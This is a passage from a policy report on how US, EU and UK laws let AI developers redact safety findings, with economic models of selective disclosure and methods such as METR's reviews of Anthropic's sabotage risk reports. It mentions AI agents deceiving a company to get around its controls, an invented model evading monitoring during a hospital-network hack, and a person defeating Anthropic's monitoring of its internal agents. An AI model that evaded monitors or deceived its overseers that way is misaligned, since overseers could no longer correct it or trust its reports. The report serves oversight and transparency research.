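SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Nobody was injured in the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

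### Redacting a paragraph under SB 53

Suppose a large developer has tested a new model's hacking ability and wants to include this invented paragraph in its public report:

> In 6 of 20 attempts, the model broke into a copy of a hospital network with no human help. It got in through an unfixed flaw in the login page of Program X. It worked for up to 40 hours, using a tool we built that saves useful partial results. Our monitoring missed the attack when the model spread it across several accounts. We conclude that the model crosses our threshold for unsupervised cyberattacks.

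The developer can remove the program's name and the flaw's location to protect public safety. It can't use the cybersecurity ground to remove them, because that ground covers only the developer's own systems and Program X belongs to someone else. It can use the cybersecurity ground to withhold the weakness in its monitoring, at least until it fixes the problem. The description of the tool might be a trade secret.

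None of the grounds clearly fits the first and last sentences. A redaction has to be "necessary" to protect public safety, and an attacker would learn very little from a success rate of 6 in 20, though the developer could argue that the figure would encourage attackers. Publishing it wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

For each redaction, the developer has to describe what it removed and why, so the published version might read:

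> In 6 of 20 attempts, the model broke into a copy of a hospital network with no human help. [To protect public safety, we removed details of an unfixed flaw in another company's software.] It worked for up to 40 hours, using [we removed the description of an internal tool because it is a trade secret]. [We removed one sentence to protect our cybersecurity.] We conclude that the model crosses our threshold for unsupervised cyberattacks.

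The third note is vaguer than the others because mentioning a gap in the monitoring would alert attackers to it. SB 53 allows this vagueness because it requires developers to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". But a developer could use the same note to hide an embarrassing sentence that had nothing to do with security, and readers couldn't tell.

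The developer also has an easier option, which is not to publish the paragraph at all. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of the assessments and their results, and doesn't define the word. The developer could write:

> We tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks without supervision. It crossed our threshold. No outside evaluator took part.

This version gives the result and the extent of outside involvement, as the law requires, though the report would also have to summarise any other steps the developer took under its framework. It omits the success rate, the 40 hours and the monitoring failure, but because it contains no redactions, the developer has nothing to explain. As the law is worded, the developer also doesn't have to keep the longer paragraph for five years. A developer that publishes a detailed report with marked redactions therefore has more legal duties than one that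 publishes three vague sentences.

### What the developer decides for itself

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, so it couldn't write in a summary that the model had struggled with network attacks and omit that it crossed the threshold. But the ban doesn't apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a developer that honestly thought the omitted details were unimportant.

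The developer writes the framework, including the threshold at which a result counts as alarming. It then decides what belongs in the summary, whether a redaction is necessary, and how much of its reason for redacting it can safely publish. New York's law is slightly more demanding because it requires the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", but its rules on summaries and redactions are the same.

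California can challenge a developer's redactions only after the developer has made them. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and a report with unjustified redactions might count as noncompliant. A lawsuit might also force the developer to produce the redacted text. But the attorney general first needs some reason to suspect a problem, and the best evidence is likely to be in that text.

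The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in the $1 million maximum in less than half an hour. The analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, which is about four and a half hours of revenue for that developer. Under the EU's 3% limit, the company could be fined up to $600 million.

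New York could narrow some of the gaps without a new law. RAISE creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional publication requirements. The office might, for example, require summaries to state the number of attempts and successes for each test.

### The auditor in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires someone outside the company to check the redactions. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

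The audit under SB 315 covers compliance with a whole section of the law, including its rules on redactions and misleading statements, although the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to review redactions. An auditor who compared the invented paragraph with the published version could therefore report whether the third redaction hid a real security problem.

That check is useful but limited. The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, not whether its model is safe. If the developer had published the three-sentence summary instead, the auditor would have no redactions to assess but could still ask whether the summary was misleading.

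The developer can also redact the audit report. It has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary of the findings, and it sends state officials the same redacted copy. Officials can ask to see the report, but this access is also subject to redactions, and the law gives them no clear way to demand an unredacted version. Yet another part of the law exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one.

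California considered a similar requirement. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties and to report how much outside evaluators were involved.

### Full reports for the regulator in Europe

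The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose more to the regulator than the American state laws do, but less to the public. Companies that make general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they used for training. If their models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, they must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require them to publish the results.

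Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A company that follows the Code's safety chapter gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a full model report covering the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The company can withhold passages from the AI Office only if national security law requires it.

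Under the Code, the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", which is a broader term than the "trade secrets" of the American laws. For example, a planned launch date might be commercially sensitive without being a technical secret that a competitor could copy. The company doesn't have to mark what it has removed.

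Under the Code, the AI Office would receive the full account behind the invented paragraph, including the monitoring failure, and could judge whether the public summary was fair. But it could not simply publish what the company had left out. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to keep what they learn confidential, and specifically protects trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. It also allows officials to request only the information strictly necessary for their work.

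A company that hasn't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but it can show its compliance in another way. The AI Office may then have to ask for evidence that a signatory would have sent automatically.

### The Commission's first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month, it sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

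Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety and security, including independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports use the figure of 30 for both sets combined. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman to that effect and says the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

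The sources also disagree about the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's article appeared on 26 August.

Ignoring the Commission's requests would have been risky for companies, whatever the requests were called. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI *system*, such as a finished product built on a model, but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Commission. These requests went to the makers of *models*, who come under a different part of the Act. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with an information request.

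The requests are a preliminary step and don't mean that a company has broken the law, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

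The public has learned what the Commission asked about, but little of what companies answered. Article 78 is a good reason to keep trade secrets out of any later public account, but a weaker reason to withhold how many companies received the safety questions and how many replied in full.

### Employees who have read the full version

If a developer redacts something improperly, its own staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. It also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

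SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report any suspected breach of the law's transparency rules, but a danger they report must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect someone who gives withheld material to a journalist. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, so an outside evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement isn't protected.

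Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Anyone who reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors normally hear about reports every quarter. Illinois has similar rules but lacks California's provisions on the burden of proof. RAISE has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on other laws.

The European Commission has set up confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Act also applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. That directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

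### What US agencies can refuse to release

Once a government agency has a finding, freedom-of-information law determines whether the public can demand it. The state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure. Federal agencies such as CAISI have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, two of which are especially relevant to AI testing.

Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. A requester can challenge the withholding in court, and a judge can read the record privately, but judges usually defer to agencies about the harm that disclosure would do. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can also classify a document after someone has requested it, if the information meets the usual standards and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision for each document. An agency may therefore be able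 to withhold a record even if an official earlier said it was unclassified, as in the remark Protect Democracy quoted in its lawsuit over the testing framework.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, many courts treated commercial information that a company had to submit as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from the food-stamp programme. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps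 it private and the government has promised to do the same.

Developers can easily meet that standard. A company that gives CAISI its unpublished test results will normally have kept them private, and can ask for a promise of confidentiality before handing them over. Three justices disagreed in part because they thought the government should also have to show that release would cause genuine harm.

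A 2016 amendment to the Act may restore some of that requirement. It lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4, the harm must be to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information. This is of limited help to people who request safety findings, because disclosing that a model is dangerous could well harm its developer's finances.

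Exemption 4 is a weaker ground for withholding an agency's own findings. If CAISI runs a test and calculates a score, it has produced the score itself rather than obtained it from the developer. It could still withhold parts of its report that reveal what the developer supplied, such as details of the model's architecture. The Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from exempt material. If a CAISI report contained the invented paragraph about the hospital network, the agency might have good grounds to withhold the flaw in Program X, but it would need a separate reason to withhold the 6 successes in 20 attempts.

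### What British agencies can refuse to release

UK AISI is part of a government department, so people can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 24 lets it withhold information when this is required to safeguard national security. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Under both exemptions, officials must also decide whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The American exemptions for classified and commercial information don't include this step.

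A developer can get stronger protection by supplying information in confidence. Section 41 exempts information from outside the government if someone could sue for breach of confidence over its release. The exemption has no separate public-interest test, though a court can consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach would be lawful. As in the United States, this protects what the developer handed over better than it protects what the institute discovered itself.

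The strongest exemption, Section 23, covers anything that the intelligence agencies supplied or that relates to them, and officials don't have to weigh the public interest before using it. GCHQ is one of those agencies, so if its National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI with a hacking test, the institute could refuse to release the centre's contribution even if it contained nothing dangerous.

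## How justified secrecy can hide bad results

Each of these laws lets a developer or an agency withhold information for a good reason, and outsiders can rarely check whether the stated reason is the real one. A developer whose model did badly in a safety test can stay silent and look just like one that is keeping a trade secret or an unfixed flaw confidential. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly in companies that know more about their products or profits than buyers and investors do. Their models show roughly how much bad news can go undisclosed when there are a few genuine secrets.

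### The unravelling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will find it hard to stay quiet about it. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose each developer has one safety result between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every value is equally likely. Publishing itself has no drawbacks, and readers can check that a published result is true. If nobody published, readers would assume that each model was average, at 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent developers were all below 0.5 and would assume 0.25 for them. Developers above 0.25 would then want to publish too, the assumption would fall to 0.125, and so on. In the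 end, only a developer with a result of 0 would have no reason to publish.

This works only if readers can treat silence as an admission of bad results, and they can't do that when silence sometimes has an innocent explanation. If it did work for AI, there would be little need for disclosure laws.

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia added a penalty for publishing, such as the harm done when a rival uses the information. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.1 on the safety scale, developers with results below some threshold t will stay silent, and readers will assume t/2 for them. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2, and the worst fifth stay silent. If the penalty were 0.3, the worst three-fifths would stay silent, and at 0.5 or above nobody would gain by publishing.

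Readers still learn something from silence in Verrecchia's model, because every silent developer has a worse result than every developer that publishes. They can't draw that conclusion in Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be one of them. The mathematics is the same if some developers have a result but can't release it, as long as their reason is unrelated to how good the result is.

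### How many results can hide

Let q be the share of developers that must stay silent for good reasons. Their results average 0.5, like everyone's. The others can choose, and they hide any result below a threshold t, so their hidden results average t/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume the average of all the silent developers:

[q × ½ + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

A developer with a result of exactly t is indifferent between publishing and hiding, so this average must equal t. Solving for t gives:

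t = √q / (1 + √q)

If q is 25%, t is one-third. Out of 100 developers, 25 must stay silent. Of the other 75, the 25 with the worst results also stay silent, so half of all results are unpublished. Readers assume a result of 0.33 for all 50 silent developers. This underrates the 25 with a good reason for silence, who average 0.5, and overrates the 25 hiding bad results, who average 0.17.

Suppose any model with a result below 0.2 is too dangerous to release. There would be 20 such models, all among the 50 with unpublished results. A regulator that restricted every developer that didn't publish would catch all 20 and wrongly restrict 30 others.

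The table gives the result for other values of q.

| Must stay silent | Choose to hide | Total unpublished | Share of silent developers that are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 21% | 70% | 30% |

A few justified secrets can allow many developers to hide bad results. If only one developer in 100 has a good reason for silence, nine others with bad results can stay silent too. Narrowing the legal grounds for secrecy therefore helps less than one might expect. Cutting the share of developers with a good reason for silence from 25% to 4% would reduce the share hiding bad results only from 25% to 16%.

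### Where AI testing departs from the model

In Dye's model, a good reason for silence is unrelated to the result. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the two are often related, because an AI model that gives real help with a weapon produces more hazardous material than one that fails. Suppose the 25% of developers who must stay silent all have results below 0.5, so that half the developers in that range have a good reason and nobody above it does. Readers would then infer worse results from silence, and the threshold for publishing would fall from 0.33 to about 0.21. Only about 10% of developers could hide a bad result by choice, instead of 25%. But even justified silence would then be evidence of a bad result, which is a problem for anyone who wants readers to treat secrecy as neutral.

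The models also assume that readers know what there is to disclose, but outsiders may never hear of some of the many tests an AI developer runs. If a developer ran five unrelated tests and published only the best result, the published figure would average 0.83 even though the average test came out at 0.5. McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a developer publishes only the results from tests with the model's safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if somebody found a jailbreak. They also note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, though that was for general ability, not safety.

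A developer can also publish something too vague to check, such as the three-sentence summary that SB 53 appears to allow. Grossman and Milgrom assumed readers could verify a result, but readers of a system card usually can't.

Lastly, unravelling requires readers to penalise developers for not publishing. A customer who chooses a model for its price or coding ability may never look at its safety results. Customers may even welcome an alarming result, since a high score in a hacking test is also evidence of a capable model. A developer that publishes frightening results therefore isn't necessarily being candid against its own interests, which makes its motive harder to infer.

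### Whether developers bind themselves in advance

A developer that wants readers to trust its redactions could decide what to publish before it sees the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage severe risks. It used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

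All 12 companies scored 0% on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The score covers only written promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. Four of the 12 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) later let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval.

The study is less informative about redaction because none of its 65 criteria covers redaction rules alone. The closest one gives a single score for whether a company's assessments are public "with predefined criteria" and whether it will notify the authorities when a model crosses a danger threshold, so a high score doesn't prove that a company has fixed its redaction rules in advance. Scores ranged from 0% for Magic and Naver to 90% for Anthropic. Microsoft, which scored 75%, promises to publish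 evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards". Stelling and colleagues want it to set its redaction criteria beforehand, since almost any omission could fit that phrase. In its framework, xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes.

Companies also change their frameworks without drawing attention to it. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared versions of these frameworks. Readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developer's account, and these changes tended to loosen the rules. Security doesn't explain these omissions, because the frameworks were already public and an attacker would learn nothing new from a list of changes. Carelessness might explain them, and the study expressly makes no claim about intent.

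### Whether competition brings more disclosure

If competition were pushing developers to disclose their results, the more careful ones would publish more to set themselves apart, and the others would have to follow. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed, from training data to the handling of incidents. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before.

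Changes to the index, which had new questions and new companies in 2025, may explain part of that fall. Six companies also did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. But the ranking is hard to reconcile with unravelling. IBM scored 95, while the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

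Five of the questions were about risk. They asked whether the company disclosed which risks it had considered, the results of its own tests, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, who had tested the model before release, and which outside parties it had hired to assess risks. The average score was 32%. OpenAI and Anthropic each met three of the five, Google and Meta each met one, and xAI met none. Publishing the code and prompts for a weapons test could be hazardous, but naming an outside evaluator rarely is. However, a company that hired no outside evaluator has no name to publish, which is Dye's original problem of managers with nothing to disclose.

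No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model's abilities. The figure would be useless to an attacker, but the companies may not have measured it, or may have worried about what it would reveal about their data. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason companies stay silent about training data. Such lawsuits can make Verrecchia's cost very large. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

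Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores means companies largely choose how open to be. That seems right for routine facts, but IBM's disclosures are weak evidence of what frontier developers can safely publish about dangerous capabilities, because its model was much less capable than theirs. A company also gets the same point for disclosing a reassuring fact as for an alarming one, so readers can't tell from a low score whether the missing facts are bad.

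Companies had left some information unpublished simply because nobody had asked for it. When the researchers sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of about 19 answers each, and scores rose by nearly 10 points.

### Comparing reports with a standard

A narrower audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and each included some useful details that the other two left out.

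This kind of comparison is better evidence about motive than a total score. If one developer publishes how many experts marked its biology test and nothing bad follows, a rival will struggle to argue that the same fact about a similar test is too dangerous to publish. The frameworks can be compared in the same way. In Stelling and colleagues' study, a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. Even so, a rival that leaves the fact out may not have thought to include it, or its staff may have run out of time before the launch.

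All of these studies rely mainly on what companies disclosed, and motive is hard to establish without internal records. McCaslin and colleagues mention cases from other industries in which the motive became clear. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, and asbestos companies called their products harmless when their own research contradicted them. In the asbestos case, people could compare what the companies knew with what they told the public. Outsiders can't yet do that for most AI findings, and anonymous accounts, like those about NIST's unpublished exercise in 2024, are often the best evidence available.

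### When silence is innocent

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold a favourable result. Suppose testers tried 40 ways to get past a model's filters and none worked. The developer would like to publish the full list, but attackers could use it to skip those methods. A reader who assumes that every withheld result is bad will be unfair to this developer.

A published score can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biology tests that developers describe in public. Around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that a computer can mark. Models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks, and it is unclear what a top score implies about anyone's ability to make a weapon. A developer might reasonably fear that journalists would report "answers 90%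 of virology questions" as "can build a virus".

But Epoch AI still judged that the scores made the danger plausible, and that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards because of them. In most cases, a misleading score is a reason to publish an explanation with it, as METR did with its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fear of misleading people is also suspect if a developer publishes weak evidence of safety but withholds equally weak evidence of danger.

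### Signs that separate the two

The best sign of justified silence is a rule that the developer wrote before it had the result. In Dye's model, developers can hide bad scores only because they decide whether to publish after they know their score. If they followed a rule that didn't depend on the score, the silent developers would average 0.5, like everyone else, and readers would have no reason to suspect them. The rule has to be specific. "We may remove sensitive information" rules nothing out, but outsiders can check whether a developer follows a rule such as "We publish the number of attempts and successes in every test, and never the prompts."

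A complete list of tests is nearly as useful, because it prevents a developer from quietly dropping one. Scientists call leaving studies with unwelcome results unpublished the file-drawer problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, asks evaluators to explain how they deal with this problem. It also asks them to disclose whether they ran a test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, who received the results and when, and how they decide which sensitive details to withhold. A developer that lists 12 tests, gives results for nine and explains why it withheld the other three gives readers much less reason for suspicion than one that reports nine and doesn't mention the rest.

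Readers can also compare a developer's reports over time to check whether it treats good and bad results alike. If a company publishes its models' scores on a hacking test four times in a row and then calls the fifth score too sensitive, something about the result has probably changed, because the type of information is the same. The company may still have a genuine reason, since a very high score could encourage attackers. In that case, it could give a range, or at least confirm that the score rose.

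An auditor with access to the withheld results could do this more rigorously. Suppose a developer withheld the scores from 2 of its 20 favourable tests and 8 of its 10 unfavourable ones. If it had picked those 10 tests at random, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. This wouldn't prove bad faith, because unfavourable results are more likely to be hazardous to publish. The auditor should therefore compare results of the same kind, such as overall scores, that carry little hazard whether they are favourable or not.

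Who gets the full version, and whether they can object, also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that a company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases its regulators, receive an auditor's full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy, and the public a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and the auditor's confidence in them. If the company and the auditor disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator would decide, or eventually a body that sets standards for such audits. A developer that agrees to this before the test begins risks losing a dispute over a result it badly wants to hide.

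## Checking findings that stay confidential

Outsiders can learn something about a finding even when they can't read it. Someone they trust can read it for them, the finding's owner can publish part of it or publish it later, or a computer can test the model in a way neither side can easily fake. Each method still requires outsiders to trust something different.

| Method | Who sees the finding | What the public learns | What the public has to trust |
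|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the full report | The reviewer | Whether the redactions matter | The reviewer, and facts that only the developer can check |
| Sharing between developers | Other developers | Often nothing | That companies act on warnings |
| Removing names | Everyone, without the names | What some models can do | The publisher's choice of models and tests |
| Delayed release | Insiders now, everyone later | Nothing until release | That the release happens and is complete |
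| Secure enclave | Nobody sees both the model and the test | A score | The hardware and the marking program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever makes the proof | That the score is correct for a fixed model and test | That they are the right model and a good test |

### Reading the full report on the public's behalf

In early 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions.

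METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were right, and whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's. It also considered whether any cut was material to its disagreements with the report. A materiality statement addresses this last question.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

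Readers learn much more from this than from a blacked-out paragraph. But METR assessed only what Anthropic had cut from the report. Anthropic had also privately told METR things that were never in the report, some of them important, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious tasks had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in other experiments. A developer that wanted a clean materiality statement could leave awkward facts out of its first draft and have nothing to redact.

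A reviewer can also depend on facts it can't check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers an earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR judged two sets of redacted details material: estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. It agreed with the redactions, and at its suggestion the public version described what kind of information Anthropic had shared. But METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, so readers who relied on its judgment on that point were also relying on Anthropic.

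METR checked some of what Anthropic told it. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about whether training could have made the model's written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, though it had interviewed only one by the time it published. Anthropic (2025) had made the redacted text available to its wider technical staff, so many employees could have noticed if the company had described a cut falsely.

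On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 alongside its review of an earlier draft. Anthropic's revisions to the draft had led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. Because both reviews are public, readers can see what Anthropic changed after criticism.

The most useful correction came two months later, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, never directly answered the question.

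METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. A reader told only that METR agreed would not have known that its agreement depended on evidence outside the report.

Reviewing a document rarely reveals a problem that the developer doesn't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 contractors. The February risk report did not cover the platforms they used. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but even a reviewer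 who read them would have found nothing about the platforms.

Inspecting the systems themselves is a better way to check confidential findings. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Sharing findings with other developers

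A rival developer can check a confidential finding by trying it, which the public can't do. If one company sends another a jailbreak and it works on the second company's model, the second company knows the problem is real. If the jailbreak fails, the second company learns less, because its safeguards may differ from the first company's.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 lets its members confidentially share findings about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members receive details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders don't learn from the exchange whether a warning was accurate or whether anyone acted on it. The Forum could give them some idea by publishing how many warnings members exchanged each year and how many led to a fix.

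Members also have a reason to hold back, because warning others about a weakness in their own model reveals it to competitors. Antitrust risk may add to their reluctance. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is very different from agreeing on a release date, but a cautious legal department might still want to approve each warning.

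Developers can also check each other in public. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. This gave readers an expert second opinion, though the exercise was voluntary. When Anthropic disclosed the failure of its filters, it said it did so partly to get other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some may have checked and found nothing, or found a problem and fixed it without disclosing it.

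### Publishing results without names

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* reports that the institute tested five models from "major labs" and called them red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Several answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several could complete simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short tasks on their own, such as simple software problems. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

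The public didn't know which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A hospital couldn't tell whether a model it was considering had expert knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Researchers couldn't compare the institute's scores with the developer's own, or find out a year later whether the red model's successor had become safer. The BBC's technology editor doubted that the five models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that month.

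Removing the models' names made the jailbreak finding only slightly less useful, because all five models tested were vulnerable, which strongly suggested that a sixth would be too. The finding that two models could complete short tasks became much less useful, because readers couldn't tell which two.

Code names also hide less than they seem to. If readers know which five models took part, there are 5! = 120 ways to match them to the colours. Recognising one model from a distinctive result leaves 24 ways, and recognising two leaves 6. A developer can recognise its own results immediately. Colour names therefore protect a company's reputation better than they protect technical secrets, though the protection for its reputation may persuade a company to take part in a first round of tests. By 2026, UK AISI was naming the models it tested.

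### Releasing a finding later

Under a delayed release, insiders see the finding first, and everyone else gets it on a fixed date or after a particular event. The public cannot check anything until the release, when a published hash can show that nobody altered the document in the meantime.

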